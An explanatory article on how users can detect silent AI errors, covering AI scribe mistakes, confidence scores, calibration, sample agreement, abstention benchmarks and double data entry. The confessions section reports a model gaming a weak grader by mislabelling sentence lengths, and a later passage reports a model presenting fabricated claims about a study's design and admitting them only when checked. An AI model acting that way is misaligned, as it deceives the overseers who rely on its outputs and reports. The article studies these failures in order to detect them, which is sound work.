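# Designing AI systems whose reliability users can judge when errors are silent

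## Why is it hard to see when an AI system is wrong?

AI systems now transcribe consultations, read invoices, extract figures from research papers and answer questions, and they get some of it wrong. Some mistakes are easy to spot, like an empty field or a birth date in the future. Others are *silent errors*, wrong outputs that carry no sign of being wrong. Better models make fewer silent errors, but users of any imperfect model still have to decide which outputs to accept, and they can't identify a silent error from the output alone.

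Part of the remedy is to build checks around the model. A designer can have the same material read twice independently, check the results against rules and sources, send doubtful cases to a qualified person (the *reviewer*) and audit a sample of the accepted results. Much of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from medicine, document processing and research data, because people in those fields have counted the errors.

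### A false claim in a specialist's letter

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe, software that transcribes a consultation and turns it into a clinical note or letter. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the letter described Green, who had never taken psychedelic mushrooms, as microdosing them (taking them in very small amounts), and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

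She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a reference to illegal drugs in a medical document would hurt her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She did not know how the mention of mushrooms had got into it, but her best guess was an error in dictation or transcription. The software probably caused the error, but nobody has confirmed this.

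The family doctor had no obvious reason to doubt the claim, because it was grammatical, fitted the vocabulary of a specialist's letter and accounted for a symptom. Only Green knew for certain that it was false, and she found it in a letter addressed to somebody else. If she hadn't read it, the claim might well have spread. Klang (2026), a physician, points out that people copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input, so a small early error can compound across a patient's record. A later doctor who sees the same claim in several documents could easily take the repetition for confirmation.

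Most silent errors are less dramatic. Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, a collection of doctors' experiences from an Australian medical insurer, includes a letter that left out the word "not" before a mention of epilepsy, a breast cancer recorded on the wrong side, and olmesartan written in place of irbesartan, another blood-pressure drug. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an example from a preprint by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The change of mind would have been visible in the transcript but not in the note. Omissions are even harder to spot. The foot and ankle surgeon Alexandra Page calls them perhaps the most dangerous risk, because a physician who reviews the note carefully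 sees no error in it.

Not every harmful error is silent. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI-generated summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and likely angina around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The same summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". This address is an *error signal*, meaning anything observable that makes an error in a particular case more or less likely. According to the health service's representative, a member of staff spotted the mistake but then got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

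The *missed-error rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong after all checks. Both the London summary and Green's letter count towards it, even though somebody had seen the error in the summary and apparently nobody at the clinic had seen the one in the letter.

An organisation cannot estimate this rate from the complaints it receives. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reported that Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in the output of AI scribes recommended by the province. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and that they knew of no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page by the law firm Gluckstein. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because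 people report harm that they notice and can trace to a cause, and Green's urologist could not trace hers even after receiving a complaint. The audit can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the tests it reviewed used two simulated conversations.

### The cost of checking without an error signal

Suppose a research team uses an AI system to read 10,000 values from scanned records, and the system is 99% accurate. About 100 of the values are wrong. If nothing distinguishes them from the other 9,900, a reviewer who wants to find all 100 has to check all 10,000 against the originals. At ten seconds per value, this takes nearly 28 hours.

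Those hours matter because people adopt these tools largely to save time. Gefen cites a survey in which 40% of responding Australian family doctors regularly used AI scribes in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024. Gefen also cites a study, with no control group, of 263 American clinicians whose reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Requiring doctors to verify every word uses up some of the time saved, and busy doctors have a strong incentive to skim.

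Now suppose that some error signal marks 500 of the values as doubtful, and that 80 of the 100 errors are among them. The options look like this:

| What the reviewer checks | Values checked | Errors found | Errors left | Missed-error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | about 10 | about 90 | 0.9% |
| The doubtful values | 500 | 80 | 20 | 0.2% |
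| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The signal's figures are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. Real reviewers overlook some, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Still, using the signal finds eight times as many errors as the random check with half the work, and its advantage holds up under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

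Of the 500 values that the signal in this example marks as doubtful, 420 are fine. The signal is still useful, because about one in six of the marked values is wrong, compared with one in 475 of the rest, and a reviewer can use that difference to decide where to spend the hour and a half. The 20 errors that remain are silent relative to this signal, but another signal might expose some of them.

### Average accuracy and the single answer

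A system's overall accuracy is the chance that a particular value is right only for a user who knows nothing else about that value. Suppose a system reads 10,000 values, 9,000 typed and 1,000 handwritten, and misreads 18 of the typed ones and 82 of the handwritten ones. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but a typed value is wrong one time in 500 and a handwritten value about one time in 12.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia, through OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that roughly 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for instance because they implied a false authority. The rate was higher for speakers with long pauses,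 a symptom of aphasia, so the 1% figure understates the risk for people whose speech is hardest for others to follow. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

Average accuracy per value also doesn't show how often a whole record contains an error. If a patient's record holds 50 values, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

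The strongest current models show a similar gap between the average and the single case, even on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change a name, the order of the clauses or the layout. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under a stricter measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

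The 86% is a share of families, so it does not mean that 14% of answers were wrong. Some drop was also inevitable, since 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. If a model failed 3% of tries at random, it would succeed on all 16 with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The models did much better because their failures cluster on a few questions that they miss repeatedly, while they answer most questions correctly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to answers that varied from run to run. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 97.8% accurate on one try and got 97.5% of questions right on all four tries, so very few of its errors would show up as a change of answer.

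A model's success on similar questions is also a poorer guide to whether it will get the next one right than users probably think. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four nearly identical questions, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three on every try. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

The benchmark overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which was below the leading models' score on a single try. The case against judging a model by its average score therefore holds even when the model outscores people, because models and people make errors on different questions.

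### The cues that fluent output removes

People routinely judge each other's work without redoing it. An unsure colleague hesitates or leaves a question mark in the margin. Rushed work often has crossings-out and columns that do not add up. People check a bookkeeper known for care less than a new one, and they check hard pages more than easy ones. These cues sometimes mislead, but they vary with the quality of the work, which makes them error signals.

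A language model's wrong answers can look as polished as its right ones. In an opinion piece for accountants, *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, Farrell (2026) argues that AI makes it much harder to find the areas that need scrutiny because the output looks excellent everywhere. This is a practitioner's impression, but data from Kelly and colleagues point the same way. They used another AI model to label the wrong answers, and 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. An error like counting five mugs instead of four doesn't make an answer look careless.

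Hesitation survives to some extent. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The labels are approximate, and a second AI judge found less hedging but the same order of companies. Even the 39% may be of little use to a reader, though. The researchers did not label the correct answers, and hedging helps only if it is more common when the model is wrong. (The same condition applies to a confidence score, a number attached to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct.)

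How hard a task looks to a person is a misleading guide to whether an AI system will get it right. People in the study were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were least accurate. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds that people found easier. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that gave people the most trouble, but did badly at counting objects and reading text in images. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all the wrong answers. A reviewer who skims the pages that look easy and slows down for the ones that look hard may be focusing on roughly the wrong pages.

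This leaves reputation, which for a model means its record on past work. That record is useful, but it covers the model as a whole, or at best a type of task. Because errors cluster, it is a limited guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

### Trust, reliability and appropriate reliance

Discussions of this problem often confuse users' trust in a system with the system's reliability. *Trust* is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help them when the outcome is uncertain. This definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on trust in automation. *Reliability* is the system's actual record of correct outputs on a given kind of work. *Trustworthiness* requires both reliability and good grounds for the user to rely on that record. An AI scribe that makes one error in a thousand notes is reliable even if nobody has tested it, but until somebody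 does, its users have no grounds beyond a hunch for relying on it.

Researchers have mostly asked people how much they trust a system. They use a separate term, reliance, for what people do with each output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the experiments that go beyond asking about trust, and argue that trust scores do not show whether people use a system well. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it because it tends to agree with them.

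The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had described two ways for this to go wrong in 1997. They used "misuse" for depending on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See took up the pair and made appropriate reliance the goal of design. Current research applies the idea output by output. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones:

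| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A user who accepts all 10,000 values has 9,900 cases of correct acceptance and 100 of over-reliance. Their decisions are right 99% of the time, yet Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the user is just complying and would have accepted anything. A second user rejects all 500 doubtful values without checking them. This user has only 20 cases of over-reliance but 420 of under-reliance, so they misjudge more outputs than the first user but let through far fewer errors. Which user did better depends on the consequences of a rejection, which are minor if the team can simply retype the number and serious if a patient has to repeat a biopsy. A third user checks the 500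 against the originals before deciding, and is left with only the 20 cases of over-reliance.

Most of what researchers know about such behaviour comes from novices. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, so the results may not apply to experts such as radiologists or auditors.

"Over-reliance" can also sound like blame, which is often unfair when errors are silent. A user who has no sign of which values are wrong can do no better than accept them all, short of checking every one. If they rejected 500 values at random, they would throw out about 495 correct ones to catch five errors. A notice that AI can make mistakes would not help them choose which values to reject, because it applies equally to all 10,000.

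## Can the model say when it is likely to be wrong?

The easiest error signal to obtain would come from the model itself. If it gave its wrong answers low confidence scores, a reviewer could start with those, and nobody would need to read the material twice. A pessimist would say this can't work, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer will also lead it to score that answer highly.

Researchers have tested confidence scores on many models, and the scores usually do better than chance at picking out errors. But they also miss many errors, and how many depends heavily on the model and the task.

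### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, that token's probability can serve as a confidence score. For a longer answer, a designer can multiply the tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of about 0.68.

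This is the probability of one wording. If a model splits its probability between "12 March" and "March 12", each gets a low score even though the date is the same. A variation called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and taking the probability of the token "True". Both methods need token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

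Users can ask any model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, for example, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models return each answer with a probability from 0 to 100. One objection is that this number is only more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That is a good reason to test stated confidence before relying on it, though it doesn't show that stated confidence would fail those tests.

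A model's output is partly random, so a designer can also ask it the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a confidence score. If 40 of 50 samples choose option B, the score is 0.8. This takes 50 runs instead of one.

Counting identical answers works for letters and numbers, but the same answer in free text can be worded in many ways. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. The designer collects, say, ten answers and has a second model group those that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the designer asks a system ten times when a patient last had a tetanus shot. Six answers give 2019, three give 2016, and one is that the record has no date. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90.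 It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if no two did.

Entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six of ten answers agree and the other four also agree with each other, the entropy is 0.67. If the other four all differ, it is 1.23. Simple agreement is 60% in both cases.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, but not an error it makes every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Anyone comparing them would have known not to trust any. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so comparing the answers would only have narrowed the choice to two wrong ones.

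### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model reads 10,000 values, gets 90% of them right and gives each one a confidence of 90%. These scores are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. But they are useless for finding errors, because the 1,000 wrong values have the same score as the 9,000 right ones. The scores lack *discrimination*, which is how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

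Researchers often measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers by confidence into bands, usually ten, and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, so 0 is ideal.

The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 when the scores carry no information and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

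The *Brier score* combines the two properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

The table compares three invented sets of scores for the same 10,000 values. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 errors a reviewer would find by checking the 2,000 values with the lowest scores:

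| Confidence scores | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% for every value | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | about 200 |
| 98% for 8,000 values, 58% for 2,000 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.86 | 840 |
| 99% for the same 8,000, 95% for the same 2,000 | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.86 | 840 |

A score of 95% is far too high for values that are right only 58% of the time. But scores of 99% and 95% rank the values in the same order as scores of 98% and 58%, so the reviewer finds just as many errors with either pair. A team that compared only Brier scores would slightly prefer giving every value a score of 90%, even though the reviewer would then find no more errors than by checking at random.

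Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that one model came close to the constant score in practice. Sánchez asked the flagship models of six companies 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each, and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. In the easier version of the test, the folder held only the relevant documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, and these included 8 of its 13 errors, so a reviewer could have found most of its errors by checking about a fifth of its answers.

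In the harder version, with irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The exact figures are uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that came in an unexpected format. A provisional regrading lowered the 72% to about 50%, which is still high.

### What recalibration can fix

A team can fix poor calibration fairly easily if it has labelled data, meaning cases with known answers. The common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a constant. The team picks the constant that makes confidence best match accuracy on the labelled cases.

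*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports how scaling affected the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 554 placement decisions, 53% of which were right. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Scaling lowered this to 53% and cut the expected calibration error from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC was 0.644 before scaling and 0.623 after, a difference well within the margin of error.

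Temperature scaling lowers all the scores together and leaves them in much the same order, so it doesn't help a reviewer find the errors. It can still help a team decide whether to use the system, because an average confidence of 53% suggests that about half the decisions are wrong. The correction holds only for material like the labelled cases used to fit it, so a constant fitted to typed invoices may be wrong for handwritten ones.

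### How well does agreement predict correctness?

Agreement between repeated samples is an attractive score because it needs neither labelled data nor access to the model's probabilities. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested it on 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from two hard benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and AIME. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so samples rarely agree by accident.

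Each participant compared two set-ups on the same questions, drawing 50 samples per question from each. Some compared nano with mini, some mini with GPT-4.1, and the rest mini with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be right on questions where more of the 50 samples agreed. The rank correlation was positive for every set-up on both benchmarks, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

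GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on GPQA. On 77% of questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement barely lowered the risk. Agreement was a much better guide to errors for Mini with step-by-step reasoning. Its error rate, calculated from Ding's figures, was about 62% when agreement was below 80% and 28% when agreement was higher. A reviewer could use that difference, although few people would accept answers unchecked at an error rate of 28%.

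Some of the agreement had little to do with science. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, and mini's in 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A model that prefers certain letters will often agree with itself, and that agreement is not evidence about the chemistry. Other errors may come from the questions themselves, a minority of which seem to have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

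In a side test with mini on 50 GPQA questions, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness and P(True) had 0.19, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but 50 questions are too few to rank the methods. Agreement did help save money. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a clear majority had formed took 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

### Results for the models of 2026

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is several generations old. It also lacked the extended internal reasoning that newer models use, and Ding's results suggest that reasoning may make agreement more informative. Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions with ten samples per question. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time.

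Kelly and colleagues' results on easy questions allow a rough estimate of how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail repeatedly on the same question. Claude Fable 5.2 got 6.6% of single tries wrong and would get 4.7% of questions wrong on all four of four tries, so about 71% of its wrong answers come from questions it would miss all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the share is about 95%. Comparing samples would still catch these failures when the four wrong answers differ, but as models become more consistent, repetition probably exposes a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

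Asking models to state their confidence has had mixed results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by picking at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had reported 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its confidence must therefore have been somewhat higher when it was right than when it was wrong. However, a quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and it is easier to assign low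 confidence to a question like that than to a misread invoice.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on checking another model's text for errors, a job that designers often give to AI. The 9,852 test items included false facts, claims that the source document did not support, contradictions and ignored instructions. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors. The other 12% of verdicts were wrong about three times as often. Checking those would be a good use of a reviewer's time, but a reviewer who checked only those would miss more than two thirds of the errors.

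*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for stated confidence. On 100 trivia questions, two models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, which is close to perfect. Agreement among three extra samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the samples sometimes all agreed with a wrong answer. These figures are based on nine errors by one model and eight by the other, so they could easily change with another hundred questions. They are still hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't report its own failures at all.

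### Why training can reward confident guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so a guess with any chance of being right raises its expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will get models that present guesses as confident answers.

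Training also seems to damage the confidence scores themselves. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers, but matched it much less closely afterwards. Human ratings may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

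Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 9 points when t is 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

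This argument is about what a model is rewarded for outputting. A model that guesses every time can still carry information about which guesses are poor. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model does carry this information, different training might lead it to include that information in its answers.

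### Training models to abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark that penalises errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

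A year later the scores are far higher, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers partially on the other 9%. Much of this progress comes from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it is still more likely to give a wrong one than to abstain or answer partially, and about one in eight of its full answers is wrong.

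Gemini 4 Carbon abstains or gives a partial answer far more reliably when it doesn't answer correctly. Only 4% of its responses that were not correct were outright errors. This measure needs careful interpretation, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%, probably because it abstains a lot. Training models to answer correctly can also make them worse at abstaining. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which extra reasoning training had this effect.

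### Training models to report their failures

OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to write a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for reporting it.

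In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, which fooled the weak model grading the answers. In its confession, it reported that it had not kept to the word counts. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting the trick in the main answers, while the confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all the failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, think this is because an honest report of a trick is easier to write and verify than a convincing denial.

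Across a set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess at 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. If it failed in half of all cases, about 9% of its failures went unreported. If it failed in only a tenth, the figure would be 44%.

For silent errors, a larger problem is that most of the remaining misses occurred when the model had misunderstood an instruction or had not noticed its mistake. An AI scribe that transcribes "irbesartan" as "olmesartan" has no deliberate shortcut to report, and it could honestly say that it followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the form's questions truthfully and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions are therefore a promising check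 on shortcuts and disobeyed instructions, but a weak one on misreadings and false beliefs.

It is also unclear how durable this honesty is. OpenAI calls its experiment a proof of concept. In the later run that Barak and colleagues describe, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that models' disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. A developer would therefore have to test it again after further training.

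Without such training, a model may admit its errors only after the user has done the work of checking. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. It acknowledged the fabrications only after Sánchez had gone back to the documents.

### Measuring a score on the task at hand

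A confidence score that works on one task may fail on another. Liu and colleagues compared five models that return a verdict with a probability, and found that the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Average AUROC was 0.75 for fabricated facts but 0.64 for ignored instructions. They also passed the strongest model's least confident verdicts to a weaker model, which improved accuracy by about two to three percentage points for factual errors and unsupported claims, but by little or nothing for contradictions and ignored instructions.

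The confidence a model reports also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a cut-off at 0.8, this changed the decision to accept or reject for 4% to 9% of answers.

The only safe course is to test the score on the team's own material, with the model and prompt the team will use. This takes many labelled cases, because the test depends on how many errors they contain. If a system is 99% accurate, 100 checked values will contain about one error, so a team that wants to see how 50 errors score has to check around 5,000. The most important result is the error rate among high-scoring answers, because people would accept those without a check.

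A team can't assume these results will hold for the next version of a model. *AgentTime* (2026) had AI agents estimate how well their finished software would do on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work by about 20 percentage points on average, and its estimates had little relation to the actual scores. Its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also overrated its work by about 20 points, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol still estimated scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half of the tests.

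## How does reading the same data twice expose errors?

Clinical researchers dealt with silent errors long before language models existed. A typed number looks the same whether or not the typist copied it correctly, so many research teams use *double entry*, in which two people type the same data independently and the team examines every value where the copies differ. Unlike a confidence score, this method works even if neither typist suspects a mistake.

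### Double entry in a clinical trial

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, describe double entry as a process in which two people separately type a completed form into the study's system and a third reviews and settles the differences. The two entries have to stay separate because a typist who can see an earlier value may accept it instead of reading the form. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines in which the team kept the first and second entries in different databases so that neither depended on the other.

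Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, followed the whole procedure in trials of albendazole, a drug against intestinal worms, in Brazil, Ethiopia, Laos and Tanzania. Technicians counted worm eggs under a microscope and wrote the counts on paper. For each of 2,415 stool samples, two clerks each typed the same six counts (three kinds of worm on two slides) into spreadsheets with the same layout. An Excel add-in listed the cells that differed, and staff looked up the right value on the paper form. They did not count differences in spelling or cell formatting as errors.

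The first clerks at the four sites made 105 errors in 14,490 entries and the second clerks made 96, about 0.7% in each case. Most of these errors barely affected the results. In Laos, however, the drug's estimated reduction in whipworm eggs was 49.0% with one clerk's data and 40.5% with the corrected data. The drug stayed in the same World Health Organization category either way, but an error of 8.5 percentage points could be serious for a team evaluating a new treatment.

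Double entry checks only the copying, so if a technician miscounts the eggs, both clerks will type the wrong number. To check the counting as well, a second technician re-examined 450 of the slides without seeing the first counts. The two technicians differed by more than an agreed margin on 73 of 1,350 counts, or 5.4%, whereas the clerks differed on at most 1.4% of the values they typed. A third technician then read the disputed slides, and the team kept whichever of the first two counts was closer to the third. People disagree more when interpreting something than when copying it, and much of the work they now give to AI involves interpretation.

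### The arithmetic of two independent readings

Suppose again that a system reads 10,000 values and gets 1% of them wrong. Now add a second reader that is also wrong 1% of the time, and assume that the two readers' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. The chance that the first reader is wrong and the second is right is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, which comes to 99 values. The reverse happens on another 99:

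| | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First reader right** | 9,801 | 99 |
| **First reader wrong** | 99 | 1 |

Software can list the 198 disagreements, and a person can check each one against the original. At ten seconds per value, this takes 33 minutes, compared with nearly 28 hours for checking everything. If the person settles every disagreement correctly, the only error that can remain is in the one value that both readers got wrong. It remains only if both gave the same wrong answer, because two different answers would also be listed as a disagreement. The missed-error rate falls from 1% to 0.01% or less.

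The second reader does not have to be as accurate as the first. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it still exposes 95 of the first reader's 100 errors. The main drawback of a weaker second reader is the extra checking. It makes 495 errors on values that the first reader got right, so the person has to check 590 disagreements instead of 198.

Reading the same data twice exposes errors mostly to the extent that the two readers make their mistakes independently. Two readers often have trouble with the same smudged digit, which can lead both to make the same mistake. Comparing their readings does not reveal such a *shared error*.

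Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, measured how many errors are exposed by entering data a second time. They used 560 forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry, on which single entry had produced errors in 358 of 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. A second operator exposed 88.3% of the errors, but would have exposed more than 99% if the errors had been independent. When the same operator typed everything again, the second entry exposed 69.0%.

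Kawado and colleagues also tested a common Japanese alternative in which one operator reads the typed data aloud while another follows along on the form. This caught 59.5% of errors when a different operator did the checking and 39.9% when the same one did. It took 57.9 hours, compared with 74.8 for double entry.

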